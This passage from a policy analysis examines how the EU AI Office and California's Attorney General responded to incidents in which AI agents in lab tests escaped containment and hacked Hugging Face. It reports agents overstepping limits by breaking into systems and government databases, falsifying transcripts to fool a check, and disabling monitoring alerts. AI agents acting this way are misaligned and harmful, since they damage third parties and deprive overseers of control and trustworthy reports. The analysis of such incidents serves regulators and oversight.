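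For several weeks the Commission did not name any recipient. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the hacking by their agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report, said the AI Office had sent requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

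"Investigating" was probably too strong a word, since the Commission seems not to have opened an investigation yet. When Virkkunen described the August requests in Lisbon, she spoke about outside testing and monitoring in general. She said the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only on Friday, 6 November. She also told ECO that "the first actions are always requests for information" and that opening investigations was possible too.

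The November questions were much more pointed than those of August. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a company gave a firm answer to that question and its own research contradicted it, the Commission would have the beginnings of a case that the answer was misleading.

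It is unclear whether the November questions were another formal request under Article 91. If they were only a letter, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably leave parts of them unanswered without risking a fine.

Before August, the Commission could examine a model only if its provider agreed. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would, if needed, make sure it got access to Mythos once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

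The EU tested Mythos only after months of delay that followed export control orders from the US government, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine is little use against such a delay, because a company that obeys its own government's orders is hardly being negligent. In September the Commission said that it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission would need such environments for an Article 92 evaluation, but it would also need them if it preferred voluntary testing.

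The Commission made its next public requests on 2 December, but under a different law. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they dealt with apps that create fake nude images of real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

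A case about the escaped agents themselves would face a dispute over whether the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

Four members of the European Parliament similarly argue that current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research, testing and development, according to The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator of the Act. Regnier rejected their argument and said that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market.

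The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that breaks into a company's servers does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But the exclusion in Article 2 is fairly plain, and judges might say that narrowing it is a job for legislators. The Commission's case would be weakest for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Its case would be stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU when the attack happened.

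Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told The New Indian Express that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore get around the problem by waiting for OpenAI to release a model developed from the same research, then asking whether its risk assessment had taken account of what happened in July. The dispute would then be about a product on sale rather than about testing, but the Commission would again have to make the kind of technical judgment that went badly for it against Intel.

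A case about a false answer would avoid most of the dispute. The provider could still argue that the Commission had no right to ask about tests, but that is hard to argue after answering the questions, and harder still if the provider had itself reported the incident to the Commission. The November questions may also reveal events after 2 August 2026, which would avoid any dispute about timing.

### The argument over how hard to push

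Before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other research and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Soares reported that they asked the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet of SaferAI said the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, and warned against waiting for a major incident or ignoring biological risks just because nothing visible had gone wrong yet.

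In July, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained more bluntly that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". In November the think tank The Future Society and two other groups sent EU leaders another open letter, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. According to Uuk, it called on the Commission to follow up its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also pointed out that many of the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing power and test results.

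The Commission has a reasonable case for starting gently, because it learned about the first escapes from the companies. At the end of July, an official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the Commission had immediately threatened them, the next company might have waited for legal advice before reporting an incident. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative, and Regnier argued in October that the rules were already working because they had made providers hand over information.

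Virkkunen's complaint about learning of incidents from the press weakens this case. She said in Lisbon that the companies' reports had not given the Commission a full picture. Cooperation is supposed to give the Commission information, and after three months of enforcement it was not getting enough.

But she also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which is a reason fines for late reports might not solve the problem. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no penalty for late reporting would have made it report an attack it did not know about. To change that, the Commission would have to punish companies for poor monitoring. This would fit the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but poor monitoring would be harder to prove than a missed deadline.

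The two sides may not disagree much about the final goal. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. A regulator could start with dialogue, issue an order after a few months and still earn the description SaferAI wants for it. The two sides disagree about whether the Commission will ever issue such an order, and only its actions can settle that.

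### What the record tells other companies

Speed is the best part of the Commission's record. It sent its first requests 22 days after it gained the power to fine, during the Brussels summer break. That is quick for a new authority, though the requests mostly concerned duties that had applied for a year, and the AI Office could have drafted them well before August. The Commission took much longer to send specific questions about the escaped agents. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission sent those questions 108 days later.

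The Commission's choice of targets is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the strongest companies it could have chosen, and questioning them in public shows some resolve. Most of the other recipients remain unnamed, so their competitors and customers cannot tell who is under scrutiny. The companies that had failed to publish a training-data summary are most likely to have broken a clear rule, but many of them may be small, and fining one of them €15 million would frighten other small developers more than it would frighten OpenAI.

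The Commission has asked about nearly all of providers' legal duties but has not enforced any of them. The copyright requests come closest to the kind of narrow case that courts uphold, since a provider either has or has not published a summary. But the transitional rule could protect a company whose only model dates from before August 2025.

No company has yet had to change anything because of a Commission order. Answering the requests took each recipient some weeks of legal work, a minor burden for a large developer. The Commission's November question about what the companies had changed could lead to binding commitments. If these only repeated the safeguards OpenAI had already adopted, they would add little beyond the threat of a fine for dropping them.

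The model of belief from the previous section gives a rough idea of how companies should interpret these events. A first request raised the probability that the regulator is active from 0.5 to 0.56. Suppose that an active regulator would follow it with pointed questions about the incidents with probability 0.8, and a passive one with probability 0.5. The November questions then raise the figure to about 0.67. Four months without a sanction barely lower it, since even an active regulator would seldom finish a case in that time. If the probability of a sanction by then was 0.07 for an active regulator and 0.02 for a passive one, the figure falls to 0.66.

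These numbers are guesses, but other reasonable guesses should also show that the Commission looks somewhat more active than it did in July, and that almost none of the evidence comes from the lack of punishments so far. Touzet's window of three to six months closes at the beginning of February 2027. If the Commission has only sent questions by then, companies will have learned little about its willingness to fine them, and they may take more notice of whether it has opened a formal evaluation.

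The courts have not reviewed the Commission's reading of the Act, including its claim that the Act covers models still in testing, because a request for information gives a company little to challenge. The first formal decision, whatever its size, will carry the risk that a court rejects that reading.

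## What SB 53 lets California punish, and the first complaint under it

The European Commission can question a developer, evaluate its model and order changes before it considers a fine. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can only sue, and only for a fairly small sum. He can sue over more than missed deadlines, because a large developer breaks the law whenever it violates its own published safety plan. In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its plan.

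### Four failures and a $1 million limit

The penalty clause in AGORA's text of the statute applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a required document, or produces one that does not meet the law's requirements
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
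- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no penalty if they neglect the duties it gives them. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a victim, competitor or watchdog group has to persuade him to act. The law also creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, as a California Senate press release on the bill pointed out. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore not itself a violation. OpenAI broke SB 53 in July only if it failed to make a required report, misled the public or departed from its framework.

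The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 percent of revenue. The European limit of 3 percent would be $600 million for the same company. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

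The limit applies to each violation, but the statute does not explain how to count violations, and no court has yet had to decide. A developer that used a model for 90 days without a safeguard promised in its framework might have committed one violation or 90. Ninety violations would raise the maximum penalty to $90 million, which is still less than 0.5% of $20 billion.

The limit is so low that the other terms in the formula for the expected sanction hardly matter. Even if the Attorney General caught every breach and won every case within a week, a developer would lose at most $1 million per violation, plus its legal costs. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $385 million a week, so it could easily gain more than $1 million by releasing a model a few days early. The paper mills studied by Shimshack and Ward did respond to small fines, but they may have expected bigger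 ones to follow, and SB 53 leaves little room for bigger fines.

A lawsuit could also hurt a developer by bringing internal messages into open court and alarming customers. But the penalty clause does not provide for an order to add a safeguard or withdraw a model. SB 53's whistleblower provisions, by contrast, expressly let an employee ask a court for an injunction against retaliation.

Those provisions may matter a great deal to the Attorney General, because SB 53 gives him no special power to demand documents, leaving him with his general investigative powers. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell him about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed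 them anyway. Engineers with other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents. The law defines four kinds, and the attack on Hugging Face clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | What must have resulted | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
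| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No known injury, and limited financial harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
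| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm needed, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

The definition of property damage also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares, so even losses from a stock market panic after an attack would not count towards the $1 billion.

An earlier Senate press release on the bill gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report, and did not mention injuries. According to the Assembly analysis, later amendments narrowed some of the categories to cases of actual harm. Without that change, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it did not have to report an attack by agents it had lost control of.

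Whether it had such a duty depends now on the deception category. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, because nobody had yet published the evidence. In late August, METR published some of that evidence, reporting small falsifications in the agents' transcripts.

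The agents tried to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. OpenAI could argue that they could not have subverted monitoring that did not exist. But the statute covers deceptive techniques that a model uses "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and that wording could include an attempt that was bound to fail.

The law also has an exception for tests, but it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

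They expected the most trouble with the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less harm than 50 deaths. A prosecutor could answer that the condition concerns risk, not harm, and that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. However, the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk. The most alarming part of the July attack was that hundreds of agents worked together to break into another company, and small falsehoods in their transcripts added little to that danger. OpenAI probably had no duty to report, though a court might disagree.

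### What the Office of Emergency Services decided

State officials reached the same conclusion with less doubt. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later, but Snow's office showed no sign of reconsidering. In a statement Mission Local published in September, a spokesperson said the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

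That position would weaken any later lawsuit over a missing report, because OpenAI could tell the judge that the state office in charge of the reports had read the law the same way. If the deception category did apply, OpenAI's deadline was 4 August, 15 days after its staff connected the attack to their own test. If the company only learned of the falsified transcripts through the August investigations, the deadline was 10 September at the latest.

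There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report anyway. KQED noted that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not mean it filed an incident report. Nobody can settle the question with a public records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The first official clue may come in 2027, when the office must begin sending the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals. A total of zero would suggest that no developer had filed a report that the office accepted as a critical safety incident.

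Even if the law had required a report, officials might have learned little from it. A report only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It would not have shown that OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages in May, or that the company had monitoring tools it did not run. Arnold and Llerena want states to give their agencies investigative powers for this reason. They also point out that laws in New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so those states would have the same gap.

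The duty to send the office a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use looks better suited to an attack by an unreleased model, since it does not depend on harm. But SB 53 sets no minimum for the number or thoroughness of these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to do fewer assessments, or worse ones.

An unusual coalition wants to change the reporting rules because they are so narrow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. In late August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that the company wanted an amendment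 requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The amendment would have required little change at OpenAI, which was about to announce its own compulsory monitoring, but it would also have bound OpenAI's competitors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety plan required. The model came out on 5 February, and Nolan (2026) reported the accusation five days later in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

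The plan in question is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to rate whether a model's dangerous abilities have reached a High or a Critical level. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

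GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that the model was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on computer networks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent for the previous model. OpenAI gave it the High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model belonged in that category.

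Some of the safeguards that go with the rating are meant to stop people from using the model for attacks. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically and required heavy users of the model's hacking abilities to prove their identity. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer does not want. Such a model might deceive staff, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

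OpenAI came close to conceding that it lacked adequate safeguards of this kind. It had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this was not enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

OpenAI argued that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating before the company used it internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in OpenAI's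 tests and that the company's internal experts agreed.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He accused OpenAI of blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, partly supports each side. Its account of what each rating would require listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model with a High cyber rating, without mentioning long-range autonomy. But it qualified this with "probably", so at least one careful reader had found the framework hard to interpret ten months before OpenAI had any reason to say so.

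### How strong the case would be in court

If the High rating alone triggered the safeguards, the Attorney General would have little left to prove, because OpenAI itself had announced the rating and described the limits of its monitoring in a public system card. That disclosure would make it hard to accuse the company of misleading anyone about those limits, but would help to show that it had broken its framework.

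If the framework also required long-range autonomy, he would have to show that the model had it, and the evidence is mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete any of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios and was weak at long-term planning. But OpenAI's system card described some of the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not show that the model lacked the ability, especially since a less advanced predecessor had already led rankings for autonomous work.

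A trial on that question would resemble the part of the Intel case that the Commission lost, with experts arguing over a technical judgment. The Attorney General would do much better to argue about the wording. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might help him. Judges also often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and nobody knows whether they would read one the same way when a penalty depends on it.

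SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to statements, not to a failure to follow the framework. It could cover OpenAI's claim to Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". If OpenAI failed to follow the framework because of an honest misreading, its good faith might reduce the penalty but would not remove the violation.

OpenAI has a better argument on policy, which is that a lawsuit might make developers slower to admit that a model could be dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating without being sure that the model deserved it. If a precautionary rating brings legal duties, a company with a borderline model has a reason to choose the lower rating. But a framework would mean little if a company could announce a High rating and then choose which of the resulting safeguards to adopt.

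The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no public sign that the complaint has led to anything since. The office may have investigated confidentially, decided that OpenAI's interpretation was right, or set the matter aside. The lack of public action would count as forbearance only if the office concluded that OpenAI had broken the law and then let the matter drop.

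Competitors can infer little from the Attorney General's silence. Suppose the probability of public action on such a complaint within ten months is 0.15 under an active Attorney General and 0.03 under a passive one. The lack of public action would then lower the probability that he is active from 0.5 to only 0.47. He did announce an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by early September, according to Mission Local. Since he sometimes publicises investigations, it is slightly more likely that he never opened one into GPT-5.3-Codex.

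The July attack made the February dispute look less like a technicality. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required it to guard against misbehaviour by models it was using internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test on which it had not run its monitoring tools. The attack involved different models, and safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex might not have covered that test. But the Midas Project had identified this kind of risk when it could point to, at most, a missing precaution.

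### A plan that its author can reword

OpenAI wrote the passage that it later called ambiguous, and any large developer could do the same. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including deciding whether a model is dangerous, reducing the danger, using outside assessors and managing the risks of internal use. The law does not prescribe how safe the result must be. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

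If a company promises to run a particular test before every release and then skips it, the Attorney General can easily show a violation, but he would have almost no case against a company that promised only to "assess risks as appropriate." AI developers can also rewrite their frameworks, whereas the paper mills could not rewrite their pollution permits after the regulator fined a neighbouring mill. A first penalty for breaking a framework might therefore lead other companies to keep their promises or to make vaguer ones.

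Companies can also change a framework at any time without anyone's approval, and the law does not forbid weakening it. They must review the framework once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a rule and release a model under the new version almost a month before publishing it.

OpenAI's note about long-range autonomy shows how a developer might avoid even this requirement. If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. But OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, and promised only to make the point clearer in future versions. If courts accept that description too readily, a company could change its framework through footnotes in its product reports.

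A prosecutor may also have to establish which document is legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its *Preparedness Framework* and uses thresholds for deaths and property damage close to those in SB 53. In February, OpenAI argued about what the *Preparedness Framework* meant, but apparently did not claim that it was the wrong document. A company with several overlapping safety plans might well try that defence in court.

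Companies appear to be under pressure to weaken the promises in these plans. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found in a review cited by KQED that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 makes it easier to see when a company weakens a promise in its published framework, but does not stop the company from doing so.

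### Why a published promise still helps

The case for this design starts with how little governments know about AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) argue that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, so that officials can check it and write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* makes a similar case for beginning with transparency. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One author now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

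The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is fairly good evidence for their argument. Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored its framework without breaking any law specifically about such frameworks. Under SB 53, an outside group compared two public documents and named a specific safeguard that seemed to be missing, less than a week after the model came out. The Senate press release contrasted SB 53 with the EU's rules, under which companies give their safety plans to the regulator privately. A European watchdog might not have been able to make the comparison, and the AI Office's general complaint tool would not have accepted a complaint about the provider's safety duties.

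A vague promise also has drawbacks for the company that makes it. Customers, journalists and employees can compare it with a competitor's more precise one. A company that tightens its language only enough to satisfy the Attorney General still has to explain any material change publicly. These pressures are modest, but unlike most of the incident categories, they do not require proof of a catastrophe or even an injury.

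Publication mainly makes a breach more likely to be detected. It does much less to make a sanction likely, because outsiders see only what the company publishes and only the Attorney General can sue. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger system of independent evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have checked which safeguards were in place when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, and how its staff had understood the framework before the company had a reason to call it ambiguous.

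## California's lawsuit against OpenAI under older law

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex led to no public action, but the attack on Hugging Face did. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta relied on two laws that are decades older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets the state stop activities that endanger or disturb a community.

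### From disclosure to lawsuit

Bonta said in early September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That makes 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, a fair date from which to measure how quickly he acted.

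| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since OpenAI's admission |
|---|---|---|
| Bonta announces a formal investigation | By 6 September | Under 7 weeks |
| His office serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 30 September or 1 October | About 10 weeks |
| Bonta sues | 16 November | Nearly 17 weeks (118 days) |

Accounts of the subpoena's date differ by a day or so. A press release from the California Attorney General, posted on 2 October, says only "yesterday", while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) places it in September. The subpoena covered the attack on Hugging Face and, more generally, cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI.

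The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena, a short time for an investigation of this size. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* suggests that the state had lost patience. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In October OpenAI had said it would provide information about the attack and its response.

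A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get evidence, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles disputes. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena without suing over the attack, so he presumably thought he already had enough evidence for a case. Much of that case rests on what OpenAI had published or told his office.

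### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

The UCL covers three kinds of business practice. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law, an "unfair" one (under one common test) does more harm than its usefulness justifies, and a "fraudulent" one is likely to deceive the public. Fraud under the UCL is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any customer relied on its statements.

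The state mainly accuses OpenAI of describing its testing as much safer than it was. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had already conceded some of this in its August reports, including that it had not run its monitoring tools on the tests.

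The state also cites later disclosures, two of which appear in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

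To win, the state will have to identify specific statements that were misleading when OpenAI made them. Judges often treat a general assurance, such as a promise to take safety seriously, as an opinion that nobody would rely on. A claim that staff monitored every test would be easier to disprove. OpenAI could also argue that people who pay for ChatGPT do not choose it because of how the company tests unreleased models. That argument would be less persuasive when applied to business customers who give OpenAI's agents access to their computer systems.

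OpenAI told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest that the others were similar. The complaint says that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about the incidents, so Bonta may not know how serious most of them were.

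Some of the incidents were clearly serious. The state alleges that agents gained access to software repositories, information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. IBTimes UK mentions non-public data taken from Australian government websites in June, after the first warning signs inside OpenAI and before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance

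A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the community is entitled to, such as public safety or the use of property. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke. The interference has to affect a community or a considerable number of people.

California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposes anyone with a computer on the internet to attack, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services, according to Reuters. The nuisance claim does not depend on deception, so the state could win it even if a judge found that all of OpenAI's safety statements were accurate.

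California would have to persuade the judge that nuisance law covers a risk spread thinly over millions of people, most of whom never noticed anything. Some of the best-documented incidents also happened far from California, so it will need evidence of disruption within the state. OpenAI can say that it was testing hacking ability to learn how dangerous its models were, which is useful to the public. The state would answer that it objects only to running such tests without enough containment and monitoring.

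OpenAI's changes since July may matter more to the nuisance claim than to the claim over misleading statements. A court can penalise a company for a past misleading statement, but the main purpose of a nuisance case is to end a danger that still exists. If OpenAI shows that its new isolation and monitoring measures are effective, it can argue that there is nothing left for a judge to stop. The state has tried to pre-empt that argument by pleading that OpenAI is now building much more capable models and that the number of past incidents makes another likely.

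In June 2026, before Bonta's lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint about harm to ChatGPT's users, asking a court to end what that office called a "dangerous public nuisance". California's nuisance claim concerns how models affect people who never chose to use them, which is closer to the traditional examples of a public nuisance.

### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

The caption of California's complaint cites only the UCL and the nuisance law, so the state does not seem to be seeking SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, without citing it in the caption, by arguing under the UCL that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" because it violated SB 53.

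California probably did not invoke SB 53. The introduction to the complaint sets out the state's main accusations without mentioning SB 53, and press accounts describe only the two older laws. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta's office referred to "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, which leaves out the UCL's "unlawful" branch, the one that would bring in the law. By contrast, in the office's earlier lawsuit over computer code for 3D-printed guns, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the opening paragraph names the specific gun provisions alongside the UCL.

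Bonta also had an obvious reason to publicize the first case under a well-known new law, but he did not describe the lawsuit that way in his public statements. The UCL claim could still include an SB 53 allegation, but it would be odd for the state to include one and not mention it publicly.

The omission is surprising because SB 53 may also prohibit what the state accuses OpenAI of doing. The state alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies" and gave misleading assurances about its safeguards. If those policies are part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, both acts would violate SB 53.

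The conduct OpenAI disclosed in October may also fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident better than the July attack does. The agents that disabled monitoring were doing work inside the company, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would be harder to use. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

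### Why Bonta may have preferred older law

Bonta does not appear to have explained why he sued under older laws, but the reason is probably the kind of order he wants. According to Reuters, he said at a press conference that he was asking the court to make OpenAI stop breaking the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, while the older laws allow a judge to order changes in how the company works.

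SB 53's narrow definition of an incident must also have played a part. A state official had already testified that the July attack did not meet the threshold for a report, and OpenAI would have quoted him in court. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that legislators narrowed the bill to focus more on what happens after a model's release. OpenAI seemed to think this was a weakness, since the changes it requested in August included stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Fortune, 2026).

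The low ceiling on SB 53 penalties explains less of California's choice to sue under the UCL than it seems to, because the UCL allows only $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents had violated SB 53 once, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million. Under the UCL it is $400,000, even counting both defendants. A prosecutor who cared only about the size of the penalty would prefer the UCL only if he expected a court to find a very large number of violations.

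Bonta may also have wanted to rely on familiar law. California's courts have decided many UCL cases, but they would be interpreting SB 53 for the first time. The state can also win a UCL case over a misleading statement without overcoming SB 53's good-faith exception. The federal government has repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, and a law that applies to every business is harder to challenge as AI regulation than one written for AI developers.

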